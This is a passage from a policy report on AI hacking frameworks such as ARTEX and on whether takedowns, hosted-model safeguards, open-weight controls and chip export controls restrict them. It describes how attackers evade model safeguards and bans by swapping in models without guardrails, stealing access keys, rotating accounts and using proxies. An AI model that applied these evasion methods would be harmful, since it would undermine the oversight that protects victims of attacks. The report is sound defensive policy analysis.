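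Fork counts can also overstate how widely a project is used. Mubelotix (2026) writes in *GTA 6 and the Weaponization of Copyright* that GitHub disabled the author's fork of one of these game projects, which the author had never run. Some of the 6,900 forks of ARTEX's English translation presumably also belong to people who have never run it.

A host may reverse its decision to remove a tool with lawful uses, as GitHub did with youtube-dl. GitHub took the program down after the US recording industry complained that it got around YouTube's copy protection. Users responded by posting new copies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued for the developers that the complaint was wrong. GitHub then restored the project, promised to review such complaints more closely and set aside $1 million to help developers contest them. The project's own website stayed up throughout, so anyone who knew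 about it could still get the program.

Removal was no more effective before large code hosts existed. DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, appeared online in October 1999. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, and in 2000 a New York court barred the magazine from posting the program or linking to copies. By then hundreds of other sites offered DeCSS. Protesters also printed the code on T-shirts and encoded it as a prime number, much as volunteers had carried PGP abroad as a book. In 2004 a California court reversed an order against another publisher of DeCSS, partly because there was no evidence that the method was still secret when he posted the program.

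### Would earlier removal have worked?

A host has the best chance of stopping a tool if it acts before many people have copied it. For ARTEX, that time was probably August, when only a handful of new consoles appeared each week. GitHub would have had to remove the original and its forks together, then watch for new uploads. Someone could still have moved the code to another site, but with fewer people looking for it, few might have found it there.

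GitHub had little basis for acting that early, though. Attackers were using ARTEX in August, but public reports of this came only in October. Before then, it would have looked like any other penetration-testing tool with a small following. A rule strict enough to exclude it on its features alone would probably also have excluded PentAGI and many ordinary testing tools. Hosts could act sooner if security companies told them privately about misuse as soon as they detected it, but removing ARTEX sooner would not have affected copies that attackers already had.

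### Deepfake models and casual users

Sites that host AI models have faced the same problem with deepfakes. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. By then, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute had counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 models of real people to Hugging Face, a much larger host.

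If the two counts covered the same kinds of model, only about one in seven had reappeared on Hugging Face after two months. The share that survived may be higher, because people could have moved models to other sites or kept them privately. Still, the ban probably made the models harder for casual users to run, because Civitai let people generate images on its own site, whereas someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face generally needs suitable software and hardware. Nobody seems to have measured how many people gave up.

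A ban on AI hacking frameworks might similarly deter casual users, but the effect would probably be smaller. Users already have to set up the framework and connect it to a model, and people willing to do that may not mind a longer search.

### App stores and add-on registries

A host has much more power when software keeps depending on it after installation. In March 2011 Google removed 58 malicious apps from its Android store, then remotely deleted them from the about 260,000 devices that had downloaded them.

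GitHub has similar control over Actions, add-ons that automate tasks for software projects. Projects normally fetch an Action from GitHub each time they use it, so disabling the Action stops it everywhere, but only while the block lasts. In May 2026 GitHub disabled two Actions infected by a computer worm, but in September they were available again with the malicious code still in them, according to A'râbi (2026), in *Docker Security Dispatch*.

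Hosts can also delay new software before it reaches users. Bada (2026), in *GitHub prend des mesures pour éviter que les pires cyberattaques*, describes a three-day wait at GitHub and a two-week lock at PyPI, the main registry for Python software, both introduced to counter malicious packages. Even a short delay can give researchers time to spot a malicious package before many people install it.

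Registries of agent skills need checks of this kind. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories for its report on the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. Malicious skills were still only about 0.3% of the total. Their fivefold increase may not mean that the registries became more dangerous, because OpenClaw's registry grew sevenfold in about two months of the same period.

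These controls mostly protect people who don't want the malicious software and so will accept a warning, a delay or an automatic removal. Someone who installs ARTEX to attack others wants it to keep working and can refuse any update that would disable it. An AI hacking skill in a central registry would be easier to remove, but anyone who had already saved a copy would still have it.

A running copy of ARTEX needs nothing more from GitHub, but it still depends on an AI model.

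## Does control of model weights and hosted models hold?

Controls on hosted models have slowed some attackers and exposed others, but they haven't stopped AI hacking frameworks from working. Attackers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards or use access stolen from a paying customer. Developers lose even this partial control once they publish a model's weights.

The provider of a hosted model can make the model refuse harmful requests, require customers to prove who they are, monitor what they do, and ban those who break its rules. Monitoring is especially revealing with agents because the framework usually sends the model the whole conversation at every step. Amazon saw how much this can reveal when ARTEX agents sent requests to its decoy computers between 3 October and 5 November 2026. According to CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, those requests included the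 agents' working memory from real attacks.

A developer loses all four powers once it publishes a model's weights. People can then run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, without identifying themselves or holding an account it could close. They can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. A licence may forbid criminal use, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can find. Other companies that host the model can monitor and ban their own customers, but a banned customer can move to another host or download the weights.

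### The LLaMA leak

Meta's LLaMA was an early test of whether a company could share weights with some people and keep them from everyone else. Meta announced this family of language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, case by case, for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly (Vincent, 2023, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, The Verge). Meta tried to have copies taken down, but they kept spreading, and by 10 March a programmer had one of the smaller models running on a laptop.

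Vetting the recipients gives weak protection when any one of them can leak the whole model. If each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the weights stay secret is:

P(no leak) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 recipients each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the weights would stay secret only 37% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk of a leak grows with each added recipient. A customer of a hosted model can also leak a password, but the provider can cancel it.

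The episode is better evidence of how quickly control can end than of how much harm follows. LLaMA was weaker than the best hosted models of the time, and major attacks that depended on it are hard to identify. That July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses.

### Which models attackers used

ARTEX comes without a model, so each user has to connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi models among the options. On the installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, led by DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the bureau, this was because the Flash models are capable and relatively cheap, and showed no observable guardrails against this kind of use.

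Other investigations found a similar preference for DeepSeek, though not in every case. The table adds findings from Unit 42, OALABS, the security company Deepwatch, and Trent, who summarises CrowdStrike's research on Vapor Panda.

| Attacker | Framework | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek, plus an unidentified commercial model | Trent |
| User of Hermes Agent | Hermes Agent | Mainly DeepSeek, with four other Chinese model families set up and limited use of Western services | Unit 42 |
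| Espionage group targeting network devices and cloud systems | Claude Code | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Deepwatch |
| Amateur who breached 14 companies | Claude Code and Codex | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | OALABS |

The espionage group used Anthropic's framework with a DeepSeek model for the reasoning, so Claude's refusals would not have applied. A company that makes both a framework and a model loses most of its control when users keep the framework and replace the model.

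DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and also runs the models as a hosted service. The FBI's finding about the models' popularity doesn't distinguish hosted use from use of downloaded weights. Many attackers probably used a hosted version, since large models need expensive hardware. If they used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have monitored them and cut them off. The ARTEX campaigns may therefore be as much evidence of a hosted provider not using these controls as of the dangers of open weights.

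### Did hosted controls push attackers elsewhere?

Attackers may have turned to Chinese models because of American companies' safeguards, or because a cheap model was good enough. Cost could explain much of the choice. Trent reports that in one intrusion, Vapor Panda's agents used roughly 1.4 billion input tokens (small pieces of text) on planning alone. That would cost $280 at an illustrative price of $0.20 per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million, before discounts for repeated text.

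Many of ARTEX's known users appear to speak Chinese, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. Attackers there may have picked DeepSeek for the same reasons any other programmer in China would. Restricting access by country is itself a control on hosted models, so this would still be displacement, but the restriction affects everyone in the country, not just attackers.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards matter. Refusals slowed people down in the RAND trial, and the value attackers place on missing guardrails suggests that guardrails elsewhere hinder them. But some attackers still used Western services. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks. Moses reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to compromise over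 600 firewalls in more than 55 countries.

Attackers with stolen access would be a better test because they pay nothing for any model. If they still chose DeepSeek over better models they could also use, cost couldn't be the reason. It would also help to know which models legitimate Chinese testers connect to ARTEX. Without either comparison, the evidence suggests that cheap models were enough for many attacks and that weak safeguards probably made them more attractive.

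### What happened after account bans

AI companies often report banning attackers, but usually after the attacks have begun. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code for data extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The company banned the accounts, built a new filter for similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

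It isn't publicly known whether either attacker continued with another model. Other criminals were running long campaigns with Claude Code by the following spring, so Anthropic's new defences evidently didn't catch every campaign early. The defences may have caught many others, but outside researchers' reports wouldn't include those.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its June 2025 report described a Russian-speaking malware developer who abandoned each ChatGPT account after one conversation, so banning those accounts would have achieved little.

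The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the provider detects misuse and how quickly the user can get back in. If an account lasts a days on average and a replacement takes r days, the user has access for this share of the time:

share of time with access = a / (a + r)

If an attacker's accounts last two weeks and each takes a day to replace, the attacker has access 93% of the time. If the provider closed each account within an hour, that would fall to 4%. Stricter identity checks could also help. If accounts still lasted two weeks but each took two weeks to replace, the attacker would have access only half the time.

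This calculation leaves out what a provider can learn from an attack. Anthropic could reconstruct these campaigns because the attackers' requests passed through its servers. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, investigators don't have that record and depend more on the attacker's mistakes.

### Stolen keys and other people's machines

Identity checks and bans are much less effective against someone using another customer's account. Programs usually connect to a hosted model with an access key, a kind of password that the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. An attacker with a stolen key looks like the victim, and blocking the key interrupts the victim's work too. Even so, the model can still refuse the attacker's requests, and the provider can still monitor them.

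Amazon found in November 2026 that groups were using ARTEX to steal access to AI models on a large scale, and using the stolen keys to run the AI that hunted for more, according to a statement quoted by Greig. The stolen keys power the attackers' own agents (Baba Aissa, *Pirater pour survivre*, 2026), and the legitimate customer gets the bill. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports fraudulent charges in the hundreds of thousands and underground markets for this kind of access.

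IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) describes an analysis of secrets that malware had stolen from infected computers. About 5% were for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI's, while 46% were for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Some AWS credentials also give access to the AI models that Amazon hosts, so the 5% understates the share of stolen secrets that give access to AI models.

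Thieves quickly check whether stolen cloud credentials give access to hosted models. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake AWS credentials that raised an alarm when used. One operator stole 53 in six days and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The operator asked for the cheapest model, probably just to test the credentials.

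A larger theft followed in October, when an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. It stayed online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins gave access to. The attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM's developers had accidentally exposed in May and never cancelled.

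Attackers can also use AI on other people's computers. The amateur who breached 14 companies had repeatedly hijacked strangers' Claude installations. The ARTEX agents probably tried to use Amazon's decoys as AI servers, because they sent the decoys their working memory, which an agent would normally send only to its model. In such cases, the attacker may get both the model and the computing power from the victim.

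Customers can limit the damage by replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that allow only specific tasks, as the FBI recommends in its December notice. A key that expires in an hour is worth little on an underground market, though an agent that tests keys within seconds could still use it briefly.

Companies with money and staff can get around hosted controls without stealing anything. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using a grey market of proxies to evade American providers' country limits. The developers allegedly sent millions of requests and trained their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. Several of them publish their models' weights, so if the accusation is right, some abilities of closely guarded hosted models are now in models that anyone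 can download. It is unclear how much of the downloadable models' hacking skill came this way.

### Can developers build safeguards into open weights?

A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before releasing it, for example by leaving harmful material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026).

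That lowered the model's score on the test from 90.5% to 81%. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. An attacker who upgraded from the old model would still have gained a much better hacking tool.

Research on biological weapons has been more encouraging. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to these weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did much worse on questions about the filtered subjects without a noticeable loss of other abilities. They also resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.

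Hacking is probably harder to filter out because it relies on ordinary programming and networking skills, which customers want. An agent can also look up some of the missing information while it works. This may be why Kimi kept so much of its ability, though a single test score can't show which tasks became harder. If the model mainly lost ready-made knowledge of attacks, the filtering may hinder novices more than experts, who can supply that knowledge themselves.

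### Giving defenders access first

Under staged release, a company gives a new model to selected users before releasing it to the public, so that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Mosk's results from that release were encouraging, but they cover only a small group of large firms.

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It is too early to measure the effect. The pause will delay attackers only if they can't get a similar model from a less careful company, and only until open-weight models catch up. It also doesn't affect models already public.

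Vetting requires deciding who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove its identity and purpose, while a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may struggle to. Keeping such volunteers out could give well-funded attackers the advantage that Commey describes. Approved users also become more attractive targets, since their keys give access to a model that attackers can't otherwise reach.

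Staging the release of weights is less reliable, because outsiders may reproduce the model before its developer releases it. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, partly to give researchers time to study misuse. Two researchers published their own version of the largest model more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Reproducing a frontier model today would cost far more, so a developer could probably keep a lead over independent researchers for longer, though not necessarily over rival companies.

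### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights say open models help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital can use one to test its network without sending confidential details to another company. No provider can withdraw the model or refuse a legitimate request during an incident. This argument is good for organisations with capable security staff, but weaker for a small school that can still be attacked and has nobody to run such tests.

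Open weights also help research and competition. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights spread power over AI beyond a few companies and let outsiders examine how models work. Spreading power matters especially for agents, because few companies supply their models.

Seger and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models may be too dangerous to release, and that developers can achieve many of the benefits of open release in other ways. For example, a company can give researchers deeper access to a model without publishing it. But the company chooses who may study its product, and it may exclude its harshest critics. Competition between hosted services can also keep prices down, but customers still depend on companies that can cut them off.

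Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on cyberattacks had not measured this well enough. Their marginal-risk test supports releasing a model that is no better at hacking than the ones people can already download, because attackers would gain little from it. The case is much weaker for a model that would be well ahead of every other open model at hacking. Its release would give attackers abilities that providers of hosted models could previously refuse or withdraw, and the developer couldn't reverse it.

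## Does control of computing power hold?

Controlling computing power works fairly well against companies that want to train the largest models, but it hardly restricts a person who wants to run a few agents. US export controls have left Chinese laboratories with far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, though smuggling and legal loopholes have narrowed the gap. An attacker who downloads a model needs very few chips, because someone else has already trained it.

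### Training a model and running an agent

Two rules of thumb give the rough amount of arithmetic involved:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

running operations ≈ 2 × N × T

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D is the number of tokens in its training text, and T is the number of tokens it later reads and writes. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so N can be much smaller than the advertised size.

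Suppose a model uses 50 billion parameters per token and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. If an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, sustains 400 trillion operations a second, training takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for 87 days. Vapor Panda's agents used roughly 1.4 billion tokens to plan one intrusion. Processing them with the same model would take just under 100 chip-hours, or eight chips for half a day. Training takes about 43,000 times as much computing as planning the intrusion, and the real ratio may be higher because agents can save work by reusing results for repeated text.

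Running a model also takes enough memory to hold all its parameters, including those it isn't using at that moment:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

People often store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory, though this lowers quality somewhat. The table uses 4-bit storage for two hypothetical models and the two versions of DeepSeek V4. *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026) gives the sizes of the V4 versions. The rents are illustrative, based on $3 an hour for a data-centre chip and $0.50 an hour for a gaming card.

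| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model | 30 billion | 15 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | Two H100s with 80 GB each | $6 |
| Large open-weight model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight H100s | $24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | Server with eight chips of 141 GB each | $24 |

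The memory figures are minimums, since an agent's conversation history also uses memory. Some desktop computers can hold larger models than a gaming card can, but run them slowly.

Most small users have no financial reason to rent a server. Fortune (2026) reported that at its release in April 2026, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens on DeepSeek's own service, against $25 to $30 for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. At DeepSeek's price, $24 buys about 6.9 million tokens, so a server rented for $24 an hour would have to produce about 1,900 tokens every second to be cheaper, leaving aside charges for input. An attacker with a small operation would rent one mainly to avoid monitoring by the model's provider.

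### Why chips are easier to control than code

Advanced chips can't be downloaded, and they come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, few factories can make them, and even fewer companies make the high-bandwidth memory they depend on. Large installations are also hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of a Chinese site from satellite images, which show that villages were demolished to make way for data centres.

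An order's size can also show that it is suspicious. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred.

These advantages shrink as the number of chips falls. One recorded smuggling case involves a college student with six older Nvidia chips, a trivial number for training but enough to run V4-Flash.

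### The US export controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules have changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales of advanced AI chips to China require a licence |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits and covers more chips |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide and to some closed model weights, but BIS never enforces it |
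| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, also needs a licence |
| July 2025 | The government lifts the H20 restriction, and China then limits imports itself |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The government allows sales of the more powerful H200, with a licence for each case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out the first tightening. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* was the only one of these rules to cover model weights, and the government has formally withdrawn it. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires a company applying to sell chips to China to certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for theirs.

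Legal sales under the new policy have been small. The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November, just over 1% of the three million.

Renting was a bigger gap in the controls. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that selling chips to a company with a Chinese parent required a licence. But a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in another country if their owner wasn't Chinese. In August, after Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3, the US government began mapping these rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

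BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the Commerce Secretary judged that chips sent there carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of going elsewhere, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported.

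"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Training the hypothetical model above on that many chips would take about seven and a half months instead of 87 days, but the same chips would fill 95 servers, each able to run a trillion-parameter model.

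Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

### How many chips reached China illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rely on court cases, sellers and trade records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate and compares it with two others, by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) and by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* gives a fourth, which covers a single route. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100 chip.

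| Estimate | Period | Amount | 90% interval | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 | Number of sellers multiplied by sales per seller |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projection from the CNAS estimate |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Combination of two methods |
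| Juniewicz | 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion of chips through Malaysia | None given | Gap between two countries' trade records |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, its researchers added up the chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, based on indictments and news reports, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). With an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers, this gave 700,000.

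The two results roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they aren't fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. The detection rate is also close to a guess. Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so each known smuggled chip represents four in total. At the ends of its range, 10% and 80%, each known chip would represent ten or 1.25.

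Two cases also make up almost 90% of the known total, and one is disputed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in a 2025 audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. However, Grunewald reports that Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, and that two of them told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Without Megaspeed, Epoch AI's known total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000. The US government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist in November 2026.

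Trade records provide a partly separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues found a similar gap between Taiwanese and Chinese records and estimated that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is enough power for about a million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and networking.

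Such gaps don't prove smuggling, because countries record trade differently. China lists where goods were made, whereas Taiwan lists where it ships them, and the category also includes ordinary servers. But servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also used Chinese government records and company data to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is strong, but the total could easily be half or double the central estimate.

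### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls have limited China's supply of chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Buildings and electricity are a smaller problem for China. It has over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

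Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. A related report from Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That looks exaggerated, since by Somala and Bye's estimate a 25-fold increase would match Nvidia's current output.

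Yet Chinese laboratories lead the world in open-weight models. This is partly because they could still use American chips, either smuggled or rented. Grunewald estimates that such chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also cites Chinese financing documents according to which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes them. Distillation from American models may have helped too. Because the controls were leaky, the success of Chinese models is only weak evidence of what laboratories could do under strict ones.

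Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that if the United States closed the smuggling and rental routes and withdrew the H200 licences, its lead over China in computing power in 2027 would be 12 times instead of 6. By 2030 the lead could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how fast China expands its own chip production. These are scenarios, but they suggest that strict controls would matter most over the next few years.

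Controls can also encourage substitutes. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese companies towards domestic chips and more efficient models. These companies had other reasons to do both, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. But efficient open-weight models are cheaper for everyone to run, including attackers.

Chinese chips have so far replaced Nvidia's more successfully for running models than for training them. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei said within hours of the release of DeepSeek's V4 that its entire line of large AI systems could run the model. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips to run models but had no plans to train on them. In December, DeepSeek said Huawei chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash,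 according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

Huawei's chips are catching up in training, though. Huawei says it did all the main training of a 505-billion-parameter model on its own chips (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*, 2026). A team that included Huawei has also used them for the later stages of training V4-Pro (OODA Loop, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei's share of V4's original training is unknown.

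### Could cloud providers spot a small attack campaign?

Companies that rent out chips could in principle check their customers and refuse the dangerous ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing controls without some form of such checks. The November rule is a step towards them, since it requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

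These checks suit large customers. A company that rents thousands of chips for months signs a big contract and usually has investors, a history and an obvious line of business. It might still hide behind a shell company or split its work among several data centres. BIS anticipated the second tactic, according to Morrison Foerster, by adding together sites that share computing resources. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so a data centre may have to find out what a customer is running as well as who owns the customer.

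Someone who rents one server for a week is much harder to judge. The rule doesn't cover so small an amount, and it requires checking the customer's nationality, not whether the customer is a criminal. Identity checks would deter some people, but not an attacker with stolen cloud credentials.

A company that rents out a server can't learn much from its activity either. A chip's activity looks much the same whether the model is planning a break-in at a bank or fixing a bug in a shopping app. Unlike the provider of a hosted model, a company that rents out the bare machine normally doesn't read what the model is processing. The framework often runs on a different computer, so the rented server may never contact the victim. A provider that did read the text would still have to tell criminals from authorised testers.

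Screening is also inefficient because attackers are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 small customers is an attacker, and an automated check catches 99% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The check would flag about 100 innocent customers for every attacker. A provider could investigate them all if the harm were great enough, but most providers would probably find this too expensive. Customers might also move to a provider that asked fewer questions.

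Victims' reports are more useful. When a security company traces an attack to a rented server, the provider can close the account and preserve the evidence. But this happens after the attacks have begun, as do most account bans by model providers.

### Which users the controls slow

These controls most slow the laboratories and governments that want to train frontier models. They need thousands of chips in a few places, and a shortage can force them to train smaller models or wait longer. How many months the controls have delayed Chinese laboratories is unknown, because nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips.

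Operators of large numbers of agents face a weaker version of the same limit. If one eight-chip server could support 50 agents at once, 5,000 agents would need 800 chips, slightly more than the threshold in the November rule. The operator would have to find a large supplier, or spread the work over many accounts and risk being noticed.

Controlling computing power barely affects a person running a few agents. Epoch AI estimates that China had nearly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the computing power of more than 200,000 eight-chip servers. Export controls could remove most of them and still leave far more than attackers need. A shortage might raise prices, and DeepSeek expected to charge less for V4-Pro once Huawei made more chips. But the Cairn campaign against online shops cost only about $50 per successful break-in, so doubling the price of computing would add at most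 about $50 to each one.

The controls could still affect small users indirectly. If Chinese laboratories had to wait longer for chips, the open-weight models that attackers download might improve more slowly. The delay would help only against abilities that no published model has yet, and only until a laboratory with enough chips released a model that had them.

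## How long does a new AI ability take to reach non-experts, and what is delay worth?

A new AI hacking ability probably reaches its first non-expert users between five months and a little over a year after a frontier model first shows it. That range is this report's estimate, and one of its inputs is close to a guess. Much of the wait is for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Defenders can fix flaws in the meantime, so a few months' delay can be valuable, but how valuable depends on how fast they work.

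### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to four months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the public release of an open-weight model's weights and that of the first closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. The lag shows no clear trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 was later 130 days behind.

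The lag at release is the better guide to how long an ability takes to arrive, but it measures only the shortest wait among the model's new abilities. Suppose closed models can first do one task in January and a harder one in April, and an open-weight model that can do both comes out in June. Comparing the top scores gives a lag of two months, but people who rely on open weights waited five months for the easier task.

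Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from data on how long a task each model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which turns the lag into a ratio:

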